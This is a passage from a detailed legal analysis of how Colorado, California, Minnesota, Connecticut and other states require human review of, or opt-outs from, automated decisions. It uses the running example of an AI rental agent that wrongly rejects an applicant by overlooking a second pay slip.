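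The 10 days for confirmation fall within the 45 days for the review. If the landlord sends the disclosure on the last permitted day and the applicant immediately asks for a review, she may wait 75 days from the rejection for an answer. If she first asks for further information and waits for it, the total can reach 90 days. She can ask for the review without waiting for the information, because her right to a review does not depend on having it.

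The August draft gives deployers 45 days to answer a request to correct personal data, so someone who waits for a correction before she asks for a review could spend 120 days on the process. If the deployer did not get the data from her and has no documents to support it, it must accept her assertion that the data is wrong. Once the deployer has corrected the data, she can require it to repeat the decision-making process and send her the result. The draft sets no deadline for her requests.

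These periods would do less harm if the decision did not take effect in the meantime. The August draft requires a deployer to suspend an adverse outcome "where possible" while it corrects data or conducts a review. The Act has no such requirement. For a tenant whose landlord refuses to renew her lease, suspension clearly means that she stays in her home until the landlord answers. For a rejected applicant, it could mean that the landlord holds the flat or only that it keeps her file open, and the draft does not specify which. Suspension would also start only when she makes a request, which might be weeks after the rejection. Staney's account does not mention suspension, so this provision may not have survived.

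### Who may review

The August draft adds an independence requirement to those in the Act. The reviewer must, "whenever feasible", be someone who did not make the original decision and is not a subordinate of whoever did. At a large property company, this would exclude the employee who approved the rejection and her assistants, but it might not exclude anyone at a two-person letting agency.

When an AI agent rejects an applicant, nobody at the landlord's office has made the decision, so a literal reading of the rule would allow the employee who configured the agent to review its work. She knows how the agent operates, which is useful, but she may not want to find that she set it up badly. The draft addresses this risk only indirectly, through its rules on training and pressure.

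A reviewer's training must cover accuracy and objectivity in decision-making, the information and factors that the system considered, and the subject of the decision. The reviewer must know enough about that subject to recognise when more evidence would be useful and to understand it. The required expertise rises with the stakes, so someone reviewing the denial of a home insurance claim may need to know more than someone reviewing a store card application.

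The draft also specifies that authority to override means upper management must not steer the reviewer's decision and the deployer must protect her from retaliation. Without that protection, an employee who overturned many rejections might worry about her job, particularly if her employer had bought the system to save money. The attorney general would find steering hard to detect, though, because a manager can convey a preference without writing it down.

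The August draft also bans automated help with the review: "ADMT may not assist in the Meaningful Human Review." According to Staney, the adopted rules keep this ban. It is meant to stop reviewers from relying on one AI system to approve another's output. An employee who asked an AI system to check the rental agent's reasoning might get the same mistake back with a fluent explanation. Because Colorado's definition of ADMT includes tools that guide or assist a decision, the ban probably covers a chatbot that summarises the applicant's file for the reviewer.

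The ban makes some reviews slow. A system that reaches a decision through hundreds of logged steps produces a long record, which the reviewer would have to read unaided or skip. In the rental case she can skip it, because two pay slips and a calculation are enough to decide the case. If a case depended on thousands of bank transactions, she couldn't decide it from a few documents, and the deployer could cite the work involved to argue that review was not commercially reasonable.

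### What the reviewer must examine

The August draft defines a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome. The reviewer reads the person's request, considers her circumstances, and chooses the kind of review that could change the outcome. The request form must let the person explain why she wants a review, identify the information she contests, and add evidence.

If the request suggests a malfunction, such as a transcription error, a glitch or a wrong setting, the review may consist of correcting the system and running the decision again. If the system lacked important information or used the wrong factors, or the case was unusual, the reviewer would probably have to examine the person's additional evidence herself. Three examples show how the department expected reviewers to choose between these approaches.

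In the first, a property manager's software predicts that a tenant is unlikely to pay her rent, and the manager declines to renew her lease. Her file lists lease violations but omits that investigators cleared her of some of them. Rerunning the software would not help, because it would still lack that fact. The reviewer must look at the evidence the tenant supplies.

The second tenant has no violations, has always paid on time, and all her data is correct. The reviewer therefore suspects the software, so a meaningful review requires auditing it. If the audit finds a fault, the manager can correct the software and repeat the decision. If the manager cannot correct it, the reviewer must consider the tenant's evidence from the beginning.

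In the third example, a shopper applies for a store's credit card at the checkout and is refused. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal. According to the draft, the reviewer does not have to examine the underlying evidence, because the system worked as expected.

This last example is hard to reconcile with the Act. The Act's definition requires the reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence and not to default to the output. A reviewer who only confirms that the software applied its threshold correctly learns nothing new about the shopper. She might have a good explanation for her low score, or the threshold might be a poor predictor of whether people like her repay. If the adopted rules kept this example, deployers could meet many requests with a technical check.

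The second example suggests a more demanding requirement. Under the August draft, one tenant's complaint could lead to an audit of the whole system, and an audit prompted by the missing pay slip might reveal a repeated error. The draft would not require the landlord to reopen the other rejections. But the landlord would then know about the error, and further rejections of the same kind might count as knowing violations.

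Running the system again is also hard to reconcile with the ban on automated assistance, since it makes the system part of what the draft calls a human review. A human reviewer could satisfy both provisions by diagnosing the fault without automated help and then judging the new result herself, but the August text does not make this explicit.

Most landlords do not have the information needed for an audit. The draft therefore requires developers to supply, as appropriate, instructions for determining the reasoning and main factors behind an individual output, and for monitoring results in aggregate. It also creates a category of "midstream developers", which Byte Back (2026) lists among the draft's main extensions. These companies build a covered system into their own product and supply it to a deployer or another developer. They must reasonably obtain the original developer's documentation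 and pass it on. The draft's example is a company that builds an application on other firms' large language models, as many suppliers of AI agents do. But the duty to pass on documents applies only where the company markets, configures or sells its product for use in consequential decisions. It would not help a landlord who adapts a general-purpose agent without such a supplier.

### When a deployer may refuse

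The Act grants review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft lists seven factors for judging this, none of them decisive:

- the type of review required;
- the size of the harm;
- whether the outcome is reversible;
- the value that a look at the primary evidence would add;
- the deployer's size and capacity;
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review;
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

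The deployer must prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable, so a general complaint about cost would fail. The term "marginal cost" refers to the cost of one more review, which also weakens a business's argument that it automates a million decisions and cannot afford to check them all. Reviewing two pay slips would take an employee a few minutes. If thousands of people asked at once, the business could still cite its limited capacity and a shortage of reviewers.

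The draft presumes that review is commercially reasonable when the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. The deployer can rebut this by showing that a review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. SIFMA asked the department to limit "basic human need" to food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and to state clearly that it excludes lending decisions. The rental applicant would have a strong case under either version, since the draft treats the loss of a home as the denial of a basic need and SIFMA's list includes shelter. A landlord could still argue that losing one flat is not severe when the applicant can rent another.

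A person benefits from the presumption only if the harm is irreversible, but the harder an outcome is to reverse, the more easily the deployer can show that a review could not change it. For example, a landlord might refuse a review because another tenant has already signed the lease. The applicant could answer that a review might still get her another flat in the building or a place at the top of the waiting list. The August draft does not specify whether such a substitute counts as changing the outcome.

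The adopted rules also address commercial reasonableness. Staney cites a Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor article whose headline calls the final text a "roadmap" on the subject, which suggests that some version of the factors remains. The same headline reports that the rules cover loan servicing and debt collection, both of which SIFMA had asked the department to exclude. The August draft already included an example in which a bank's system refers a customer's credit card debt to collectors, and the department evidently kept that position. Lenders must therefore prepare for review requests throughout the life of a loan.

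### The answer and the record

Under the August draft, the deployer's reply must tell the person whether the reviewer confirmed or overrode the decision, what type of review she conducted, which factors she considered and why she reached her conclusion. Her reasons must address the evidence in the case, not just describe how the system generally works. For example, an applicant who submitted two pay slips should receive an answer that mentions both.

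The deployer must also keep a record of the review for itself, which covers:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training;
- the times of the review;
- the primary evidence available to her, including anything the person supplied;
- her access to information on the system's intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors;
- whether she approved, modified or overrode the output, with a written justification.

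The times may be the most revealing entry. If an employee opened and closed 40 reviews in 20 minutes, the attorney general would have good reason to doubt that the employee weighed the evidence in each. The draft also treats a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful. It does not treat a confirmation as a sign that a review wasn't meaningful, and it could not sensibly do so, because many original decisions will have been correct.

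The list requires the deployer to record the evidence that was *available* to the reviewer. Contestability summarizes Thornhill's comment as asking for a stricter rule, under which the record would show what reviewers actually considered. An employee might have both pay slips in the file, open neither, and still produce a complete record on this point. The written justification makes this harder, since she would struggle to give specific reasons about documents she had not read.

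## California: the opt-out and the human appeal exception

California gives people the right to opt out of a business's use of ADMT to make a significant decision about them. This right applies earlier than Colorado's, which begins once a decision has gone against someone. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal the decision to a human. A rejected rental applicant in California can therefore demand a human review only if the landlord has chosen to offer appeals.

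In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), the appeal is one of three exceptions to the opt-out. The other two cover hiring, admissions, work allocation and pay, and they can leave a person with neither an opt-out nor an appeal. Some summaries miss this, including one in the National Law Review that lists "a right to appeal significant decisions" next to the opt-out, as if everyone had both.

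| How the business decides | Notice before use | Opt-out | Appeal to a human | Explanation on request | Risk assessment before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides, with enough involvement to meet the state's test | No | No | No | No | Only if another ground applies |
| ADMT decides, and the business claims no exception | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ADMT decides, and the business offers human appeals | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
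| ADMT decides on hiring, admission, work allocation or pay, under an exception | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A landlord can choose any of the first three arrangements, and the applicant has no say in the choice.

### Who and what the rules cover

The regulations implement the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy law, which protects only California residents. A Texas resident who applies for an apartment in Los Angeles has no rights under it. Colorado's law does protect applicants from other states.

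The CCPA applies to any for-profit business that has annual revenue above $26.625 million, that buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or that earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The state set the revenue figure in January 2025 and adjusts it for inflation every two years. According to a fact sheet from the California Privacy Protection Agency, the law generally does not apply to nonprofits or government agencies. A family that lets out a dozen flats could probably use the rental agent without offering an opt-out or an appeal. In Colorado's August draft, by contrast, a deployer's size is one factor in whether it may refuse a review.

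The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* estimates that 5,233 firms, or 10% of businesses, will have to comply with the ADMT rules. It estimates the cost at about $448 million over ten years, or roughly $86,000 per firm. The agency based the firm count on its own "knowledge and expertise", so the true number could be quite different.

A significant decision is one that results in the provision or denial of financial or lending services, housing, education, work or health care. This list overlaps with Colorado's, but there are important differences:

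- **Contractors.** California covers independent contractors as well as employees. The delivery driver whom Colorado's Act probably leaves out is within California's rules.
- **Insurance and public benefits.** California leaves out both. An insurer must follow the rules when it hires staff, but not when it handles a customer's claim for a house fire.
- **Lending.** The CCPA exempts certain information that federal laws on financial privacy and credit reporting already cover, so many loan decisions may fall outside the rules.
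- **Housing.** A decision does not count if the system considers only whether a home is vacant or whether payment has arrived.

California also has no equivalent of Colorado's adverse outcome. Someone whose application succeeded can still ask how the system assessed her.

### The human involvement test

California defines ADMT as technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". A decision has human involvement only if the person who reviews the output meets all three parts of a test.

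1. **She knows how to interpret and use the output.** If the rental agent reports "income below minimum", the employee should understand that this depends on which documents the agent counted as proof of income.
2. **She reviews and analyses the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.** An employee who opens a list of 30 proposed rejections and clicks "confirm all" has analysed nothing. One who opens the application and finds two pay slips has.
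3. **She has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.** An employee who can only flag a doubtful case for her manager does not have this authority.

A business that meets the test does not count as using ADMT, so it owes the applicant no notice, opt-out, appeal or explanation. Another article in the National Law Review presents the test to companies as a way to avoid "burdensome compliance activities".

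This might be good for applicants. To meet the test, the landlord must have an employee look at the file before sending the rejection, while the flat is still available. A careful check then helps the applicant more than an appeal 45 days later. But if the employee is careless, these rules give the applicant no right to ask anyone else to look, and she may never learn that software played a part.

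The business itself also judges, at least initially, whether it meets the test. Commenters who wanted stronger rules called this self-certification. They also warned of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, and asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency rejected both points in *FSOR Appendix B*, which collects comments on the revised text of May 2025 and the agency's replies. It said that a business cannot certify itself out of the rules, because using ADMT without complying would violate the CCPA, and that analysing an output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources".

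That reply helps applicants, because it suggests that a reviewer who spends five seconds on a file fails the test. However, it appears only in a response to comments, and the regulation does not mention time. The agency's answer on self-certification is legally correct but does not explain how anyone would discover a violation. A business that wrongly believes it meets the test sends no notice, so the people affected have little reason to complain.

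Other commenters thought the test was too strict and wanted the agency to replace "relevant" information with "necessary" information, because a reviewer might never finish looking at everything relevant. The agency refused, but said that the reviewer clearly does not have to examine "all" information. It did not say how much is enough, so it is unclear whether an employee who reads the application form but not the pay slips would meet the test.

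Colorado's threshold is lower, because its Act covers an output that is only one factor in a human's decision. Suppose a recruiter sees that software has scored a candidate 30 out of 100, reads the candidate's CV for several minutes and rejects her, partly because of the score. Colorado law presumes the score mattered, and the employer must produce evidence to rebut this. In California, the candidate has no rights under the ADMT rules if the recruiter understood the score, analysed the relevant information and was free to decide otherwise. Both states' rules apply if the recruiter takes the first name on a ranked list without analysing anything else.

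### How the opt-out works

A business that uses ADMT and claims no exception must offer at least two ways to opt out. If it deals with people online, one must be a form linked from the notice. A cookie banner is not enough. The business cannot make people create an account or verify their identity, though it may refuse a request if it has documented grounds to think the request is fraudulent. It must offer a single option that covers all its uses of ADMT for significant decisions, and it must not retaliate. After someone opts out, the business generally has to wait at least 12 months before asking them to reconsider.

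The effect depends on when she opts out. If she does so before the landlord starts processing her information with the ADMT, the landlord must not start, and would have to decide on her application in some other way, which the notice must describe. The opt-out lets the applicant prevent the processing herself, unlike approval screens and stop buttons, which are controlled by whoever runs the agent.

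Opting out could still hurt the applicant, because the regulations do not specify how fast the alternative process must be. If the agent can fill an apartment in minutes and an employee handles opt-outs on Fridays, an applicant who opts out may lose every apartment to someone who did not. She could argue that this is retaliation, but the landlord could reply that reading files by hand takes longer.

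If a consumer opts out after processing has begun, the business must stop using the ADMT on her information as soon as feasibly possible and within 15 business days. Within the same period, it must tell its service providers and anyone else it gave the information to for that purpose to stop too. The regulations do not require the business to reverse a decision already made. An applicant who opts out an hour after a rental agent rejects her might stop the agent from processing her next application, but opting out would not reopen the rejected one.

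The 2024 proposal also barred a business from using or keeping information that the ADMT had already processed. The agency deleted that sentence as unnecessary, reasoning that a business that stops processing the information can no longer use or retain it. An applicant might cite this reasoning to argue that the landlord must discard the agent's income figure. But the text leaves open whether the landlord must also withdraw the rejection based on that figure.

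### The human appeal exception

To replace the opt-out with an appeal, a business must designate a human reviewer who can overturn the decision and knows how to interpret and use the output of the ADMT that made it. The reviewer must analyse that output and any other information relevant to changing the decision, and must consider whatever the person submits in support of the appeal. The reviewer may also consult other sources.

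The business must clearly explain how to appeal and let the person submit information. The process must be easy, require minimal steps and avoid manipulative design. A person who appeals has to verify her identity, unlike someone who opts out. The business may deny the appeal if it cannot verify her identity within 45 days.

The business must confirm receipt of the appeal within 10 business days and respond within 45 calendar days. It can take another 45 days if necessary, for a total of 90, provided it tells the person why. Colorado's adopted limit is 45 days.

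California requires less of the reviewer than Colorado does in several ways. The regulations do not:

- require training as such, though the reviewer must understand the output;
- prevent the employee who set up the agent from reviewing its decisions;
- forbid her to use another AI system for help;
- tell her not to default to the output, though she must analyse it;
- require the business to suspend the decision during the appeal or provide a remedy afterwards.

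A California business that relies on the human appeal exception cannot refuse an appeal on the grounds that reviewing it would be commercially unreasonable. If it finds appeals too expensive, it can offer the opt-out instead.

A sham appeal could also have greater consequences in California. A landlord whose reviewer has no real power to change decisions does not qualify for the exception, and so should have offered every applicant an opt-out. The landlord could therefore be in breach towards everyone the agent assessed, including people who never appealed.

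Most businesses that can choose will probably prefer appeals. An applicant can opt out by submitting one form before she knows the result, so a business must keep a second decision process ready for an unknown number of people. Appeals come mainly from people who were turned down and are willing to argue. They also let the agent run without interruption. The exception therefore allows a business to replace an opt-out before the decision with a review after it.

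### Hiring, admissions, work allocation and pay

Two more exceptions release a business from the opt-out without requiring it to offer an appeal.

The first covers hiring and admission to academic or vocational programmes. It applies only if the business uses the ADMT solely to assess a person's ability to perform at work or in the programme, in order to decide whether to hire or admit her. The second covers the allocation of work to employees and decisions on pay, including contractors' pay per assignment, and applies only if the business uses the ADMT solely for those purposes. In both cases, the ADMT must also work for the business's purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate based on protected characteristics.

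A job applicant can therefore have fewer rights than someone applying for a flat. If an AI hiring agent rejects her because it overlooked one of her two previous jobs, and the system otherwise meets the conditions, the employer doesn't have to offer her an opt-out or an appeal. In Colorado, she could ask for a human review.

The exceptions do not cover decisions to promote, demote, suspend or dismiss workers, or to expel students or award diplomas. An employer that uses ADMT to dismiss a worker must therefore offer either an opt-out or an appeal.

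It's not clear how a business would prove that its system "works". The 2024 proposal would have required it to evaluate the system and adopt policies, procedures and training to ensure accuracy and prevent discrimination. The agency replaced these steps with a condition about the result. Commenters complained that a business could not tell whether it met this condition and asked for a duty to take reasonable steps instead. They also wanted to rely on the developer's assessment and to delete the word "solely". The agency declined, calling its standard flexible enough for many industries.

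The new condition is stricter in one respect, because a business that tested its system carefully still loses the exception if the system discriminates unlawfully. But a business can now claim the exception without testing anything, and a rejected candidate has no practical way to show that the system doesn't meet the condition.

### The notice and the right of access

The pre-use notice tells people that a business plans to use ADMT. They must receive it at or before the point when the business collects the information that it plans to process. If the business already holds the information for some other purpose, it must send the notice before using ADMT on it. The notice must explain:

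- the specific purpose, since a phrase such as "to make a significant decision" is too vague;
- how to opt out, how to appeal, or which other exception the business relies on;
- how to request access to information about the ADMT;
- how the ADMT works, which categories of personal information affect its output, and how the business uses that output;
- how the business would decide about someone who opts out, unless an exception applies.

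If a human takes part but their role does not meet the human involvement test, the notice should also explain that role. The business may leave out trade secrets and information that would compromise security, fraud prevention or physical safety.

California does not require businesses to send a second notice after a rejection. The 2024 proposal required one for adverse significant decisions, but the agency deleted it to reduce the number of notices that businesses must send. It reasoned that people would still learn of their rights from the pre-use notice. However, applicants receive that notice while filling in a form, before they have anything to appeal, and may not read it. The rejection email may arrive weeks later and does not have to mention the appeal. Colorado requires a notice within 30 days after the adverse outcome, when people are much more likely to want it.

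After a decision, a person can use her right of access to find out how the business used ADMT. The business must explain its purpose in using the ADMT, the outcome, and how it used the output to reach that outcome. It must also explain the system's logic well enough for her to understand how the ADMT processed her information. This explanation may include the output about her and the parameters that generated it.

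For the rental applicant, this could be as useful as the reasons in Colorado's August draft. An explanation of how the agent processed her pay slips would hardly be adequate if it left out the income figure. Once she saw that figure, she could point to the missing slip in her appeal. But the landlord has 45 days to answer the access request and can extend this to 90. If she waits for the answer before appealing, the two steps together can take up to 180 days. She can make both requests at once, but then she has to write her appeal without knowing what went wrong.

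One commenter objected that the parameters behind an output can involve "trillions of variables" and that no business could usefully explain them. The agency replied that the CCPA itself requires meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The regulation also allows a simpler explanation, since it mentions parameters only as something the explanation may include.

### The risk assessment

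California also requires a business to assess, before it uses ADMT for a significant decision, whether the risks to people's privacy outweigh the benefits to them, the business and the public. Colorado's legislature dropped its duty to examine systems before use when it replaced the 2024 Act.

The assessment must set out the specific purpose of the processing, the personal information involved, the logic of the ADMT with any assumptions or limitations, and how the business will use the output. It must also identify benefits, negative impacts and planned safeguards. The regulations treat privacy broadly, giving unlawful discrimination and lost economic opportunities as examples of negative impacts. Someone with authority to help decide whether the business goes ahead with the processing must review and approve the assessment. The assessment's stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing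 whose risks outweigh its benefits.

A careful assessment of the rental agent might reveal that its logic handles applicants with several employers badly. But the agency made this discovery less likely when it removed requirements to document the quality of the personal information and to evaluate the ADMT. Policies, procedures and training to make sure the ADMT works are now only an example of a safeguard that a business may consider.

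The business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. The regulations list complaints from numerous consumers about the risks of the processing as one example of a material change. Complaints can therefore force a business to re-examine a whole system, although it does not have to reopen its earlier decisions.

The duty to assess new systems has applied since 1 January 2026, a year before the other ADMT requirements take effect. Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess systems they were already using before 2026. A landlord that started using its agent in 2025 must therefore give applicants notices and an opt-out or appeal from the start of 2027, but can wait until the end of that year to assess the agent.

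By 1 April 2028, businesses must tell the agency how many assessments they carried out in 2026 and 2027, and an executive must attest under penalty of perjury that they were done. Businesses have to hand over the full reports only if the agency or the attorney general demands them, which either can do at any time. The business then has 30 days to comply.

A business with enough human involvement in its decisions does not need an assessment on the ADMT ground, but it may need one on others, for example if it sells personal information, processes sensitive information, or infers workers' performance from systematic monitoring.

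### How the rules narrowed

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024), published in October, covered much more. Its definition of ADMT included technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions by producing output that a human uses as a key factor. The example given was a score that a reviewer treats as a primary factor, so the draft would have covered the recruiter who is swayed by a score of 30. The agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) kept this wider definition when the formal process began on 22 November.

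Businesses strongly opposed the proposal. In its February comments, CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected, among other things, that the rules conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. Governor Gavin Newsom also gave feedback, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* (2025).

On 9 May 2025, the agency published a much narrower text. It dropped the adverse decision notice and the evaluation duties, and limited the definition of ADMT to systems that decide without human involvement. It removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions. It also stopped treating certain kinds of profiling, behavioural advertising and the training of ADMT as separate reasons to apply the ADMT rules.

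In its statement of reasons, the California Privacy Protection Agency said it wanted to focus on higher-risk uses and match other jurisdictions more closely. It said it made many of the changes to simplify implementation for businesses "at this time", and it may revisit the definitions later. Its estimate of the ten-year cost of the whole package, which also covers cybersecurity audits, fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion.

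Some commenters welcomed the new text, while others argued that it still covered too much and could apply to hiring platforms and decades-old business software. One critic asked the agency to regulate only fully automated systems. The agency answered that the CCPA does not limit its authority to "solely" automated decisions. It also refused to exempt AI agents that automate routine business functions.

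Critics on the other side argued that the new definition made the rules meaningless for many Californians. They said that companies could avoid the rules by adding a human with minimal involvement, and that businesses had done this under New York City's law on hiring software. They asked the agency to cover any system that assists a decision, because people tend to over-rely on automated outputs even when they make the final decision.

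The three-part test partly answers these critics, since a human who merely confirms an output does not meet it. But it does not address the recruiter who reads the file and still gives a faulty score too much weight. The final definition is also closer to the GDPR's focus on fully automated decisions, as Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes, so California now shares Europe's problem with the word "solely".

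The agency's board adopted the text in July 2025 without further substantive changes. In January 2026, Mayer Brown's *Updates to the CCPA Regulations* (2026) described the rules as newly in force. The agency was by then using the name CalPrivacy. Of the duties described here, only the risk assessment applied during 2026.

### Enforcement

The agency and the attorney general can both enforce the regulations. At the rates set in January 2025, penalties can reach $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional. As in Colorado, a person cannot sue a business for ignoring her appeal, since the CCPA lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

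She can file a sworn complaint, and the agency must then tell her in writing what action it has taken or plans to take, and why. The agency can also investigate on its own initiative and audit businesses without warning. An audit could reveal how long reviewers spend on each file, which matters for the human involvement test. When deciding whether to investigate, the agency may consider good-faith efforts to comply and how recently a requirement took effect, so it might treat early mistakes leniently.

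The agency already enforces the CCPA. Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025) reports that the agency approved a $1.35 million settlement with the retailer Tractor Supply. At the same meeting, staff told the board that hundreds of investigations and enforcement actions were in progress, many against businesses that did not yet know about them. This doesn't show how the agency will enforce the ADMT requirements, which had not yet begun to apply.

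California's new rules contain no grace period for enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Revised and New CCPA Regulations Set to Take Effect on Jan. 1* (2025), so the agency can act on a missing opt-out or a sham appeal from 1 January 2027. Colorado, by contrast, has a 60-day cure period and a court-ordered pause.

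## Other states: five ways to place the human

Outside Colorado and California's ADMT rules, state laws involve a human at different stages, and some do not require one at all. A state can let people question a result afterwards, let them opt out beforehand, require a qualified human to make the decision, require only a notice, or regulate its own agencies. In the rental case, these choices determine whether and when anyone looks at the second pay slip.

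### Questioning a result afterwards

Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act has applied since 31 July 2025. It lets people question the result of "profiling", which means automated processing that evaluates or predicts matters such as a person's economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. The right arises when a business profiles someone to help decide whether she gets housing, credit, insurance, education, work, health care or certain other services. The decision need not be automated, so the right still applies if a landlord profiles an applicant and an employee then rejects her. It also applies when the decision is in the person's favour.

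Under section 325M.14, set out in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Consumer Personal Data Rights*, she can:

- question the result and learn why the profiling led to the decision;
- learn, if feasible, what she could have done to get a different decision and what she could do next time;
- review the personal data that the business used;
- have inaccurate data corrected and the decision re-evaluated, if the decision rested on that data.

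None of this requires a human. Someone who thinks the system weighed their accurate data badly gets an explanation but no second decision.

The rental applicant might still benefit from this law. She could argue that the agent's figure for her income is inaccurate personal data, since Minnesota's definition covers any information linked to an identifiable person. Minnesota's correction right, unlike Colorado's, does not exclude scores and predictions. If she is right, the landlord can correct the figure and run the agent again, and she passes. The law does not require the landlord to hold the flat while she waits.

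A business has 45 days to respond and can take another 45 if the request is complex. If it refuses to act, it must say so within the first 45 days and explain how to appeal. The appeal concerns the refusal to handle the request, and the business can decide it itself within 45 days, or 105 with an extension. It must then tell the person how to complain to the attorney general, who Perkins Coie notes is the only one who can enforce the law. Penalties can reach $7,500 per violation, according to the legal information site Recording Law. Businesses lost their guaranteed 30-day grace period on 31 January 2026.

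The exclusions remove much of what the right appears to cover. In *New Minnesota law creates stronger privacy protections for residents* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025), the law's sponsor describes a right to question automated decisions about jobs, housing and education. But the full chapter, *Consumer Digital and Data Privacy* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), excludes data about job applicants and employees that a business collects and uses only in that context. It also excludes banks, credit unions, insurers, government bodies, most health records and much of the data that federal credit reporting law regulates. The law normally covers only businesses that handle the data of at least 100,000 Minnesotans, and those that are small by federal standards are exempt from the right even above that threshold. The right still applies to housing decisions, but only those made by the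 largest landlords.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Broadband Internet, Gaming, Social Media, Online Services* (2025) created a similar right, effective 1 July 2026. The General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-64* (2026) amended the same subsection but barely changed the profiling right, and the amended version has applied since 1 October 2026.

Kim (2025), in *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*, identifies three ways Connecticut's right is weaker than Minnesota's. The whole right applies only "if feasible", which weakens the incentive to build systems that a business can explain. A business does not have to tell people how they could get a different decision. Only people subject to housing decisions can have their data corrected and the decision re-evaluated. A fourth difference is that Connecticut's right covers "automated" decisions, so a business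 could argue that the right does not apply when an employee was involved.

For tenants, though, Connecticut's law may be more useful. It applies to businesses of any size that process sensitive data, which includes Social Security and driver's licence numbers. Many landlords ask for one or both on the application form. A family with a dozen flats could therefore owe an applicant a re-evaluation in Connecticut but nothing in Minnesota. People can also request any inferences a business has drawn about them, which should include the agent's income figure.

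Connecticut also requires businesses that use profiling for decisions of this kind to complete an impact assessment if the profiling begins on or after 1 August 2026. The assessment must cover known limitations, any metrics used to evaluate performance, and monitoring after deployment. Kim finds these requirements largely consistent with those in Colorado's 2024 law. Connecticut thus has the kind of system-wide check that Colorado repealed, along with a weaker individual right. The attorney general can demand the assessments but must keep them confidential, so a rejected applicant cannot use them to find the fault.

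### Opting out of profiling

Most state privacy laws let people opt out before a decision but don't give them a right to have it reviewed afterward. The sponsor of Minnesota's law counts 18 state laws that follow a framework first drafted in Washington State. These laws typically let people opt out of profiling that contributes to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

The laws differ in how much human involvement defeats the opt-out. Connecticut's originally covered only "solely automated" decisions, and the 2025 amendments extended it to "any automated decision". Colorado's regulators went into more detail. The Colorado Privacy Act, in force since July 2023, is separate from the ADMT Act, and its rules divide automated processing into three categories:

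| Category | What the human does | Must the business honour an opt-out? |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated | Nothing | Yes |
| Human reviewed | Looks at the processing, but without meaningful consideration | Yes |
| Human involved | Meaningfully considers the data or the output, and has authority to change or influence the outcome | No, but it must explain its refusal |

Colorado defines human involvement in *4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-2.02*. An employee who confirms a batch of the agent's rejections without reading them counts only as reviewing them, so an applicant can still opt out. If the employee considers each file, the landlord can refuse the opt-out but must tell the applicant within 45 days what role the human played, how the profiling works and how to correct her data.

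California's human involvement test makes a similar distinction, but a business that meets it does not have to give anyone an explanation. Colorado's privacy rules still require one, and human involvement does not exempt a business from assessing risky profiling in advance. That duty applies to all three categories, according to Justia's *Code of Colorado Regulations*. Rule 9.03, as published by Justia, also requires a business to disclose the role of human involvement, whether anyone has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias, and the results of any evaluation.

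As in California, opting out does little for someone who has already been rejected. A Minnesota business must comply with an opt-out as soon as feasible, and within 45 days, but the statute doesn't require it to withdraw a decision its software made in the meantime.

Colorado's opt-out also excludes employees and job applicants, and only businesses that handle large amounts of personal data have to offer it. The attorney general and district attorneys enforce it. From January 2027, a tenant who deals with a large Colorado landlord will have both this opt-out and the ADMT Act's review right, so she could opt out before a decision and seek review after one.

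### A human decision before a denial

California's ADMT regulations leave out insurance, but another California law applies when a health insurer refuses care. Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software in utilization review, the process of deciding whether a treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

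The patient does not have to request a human decision or know that the insurer uses software. A denial is valid only if a human makes it, so the control applies before the denial is issued.

An insurer could still give an AI agent most of the work. The agent could collect records, compare them with the clinical criteria and approve straightforward requests without any human, but it could not refuse a request itself. The ban on delay may restrict agents further. If an agent kept asking a doctor for more documents and this postponed the treatment, the insurer might be breaking the law without having refused anything.

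The law also regulates what the software does before the professional decides. The software must base its output on the patient's own clinical information and cannot rely on group data alone. Insurers must periodically review its performance, and state regulators can inspect it. These duties matter because a professional may simply accept a well-written draft denial. SB 1120 requires her to review the case but sets no minimum time for doing so.

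The law does not cover denials for reasons other than medical necessity, such as an exclusion in the policy. It also does not apply to the many employer health plans that pay claims from the employer's own funds, because federal law keeps states from regulating them. The Department of Managed Health Care enforces the law against health plans, and the Department of Insurance enforces it against insurers.

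In California, a patient whose insurer denies care can file a grievance and then seek an independent medical review, in which outside doctors make a decision that binds the insurer. Patients therefore get human review both before and after a denial, and the later reviewers don't work for the insurer. Neither state's ADMT rules guarantee an outside reviewer or a binding remedy.

Other states have adopted versions of this design:

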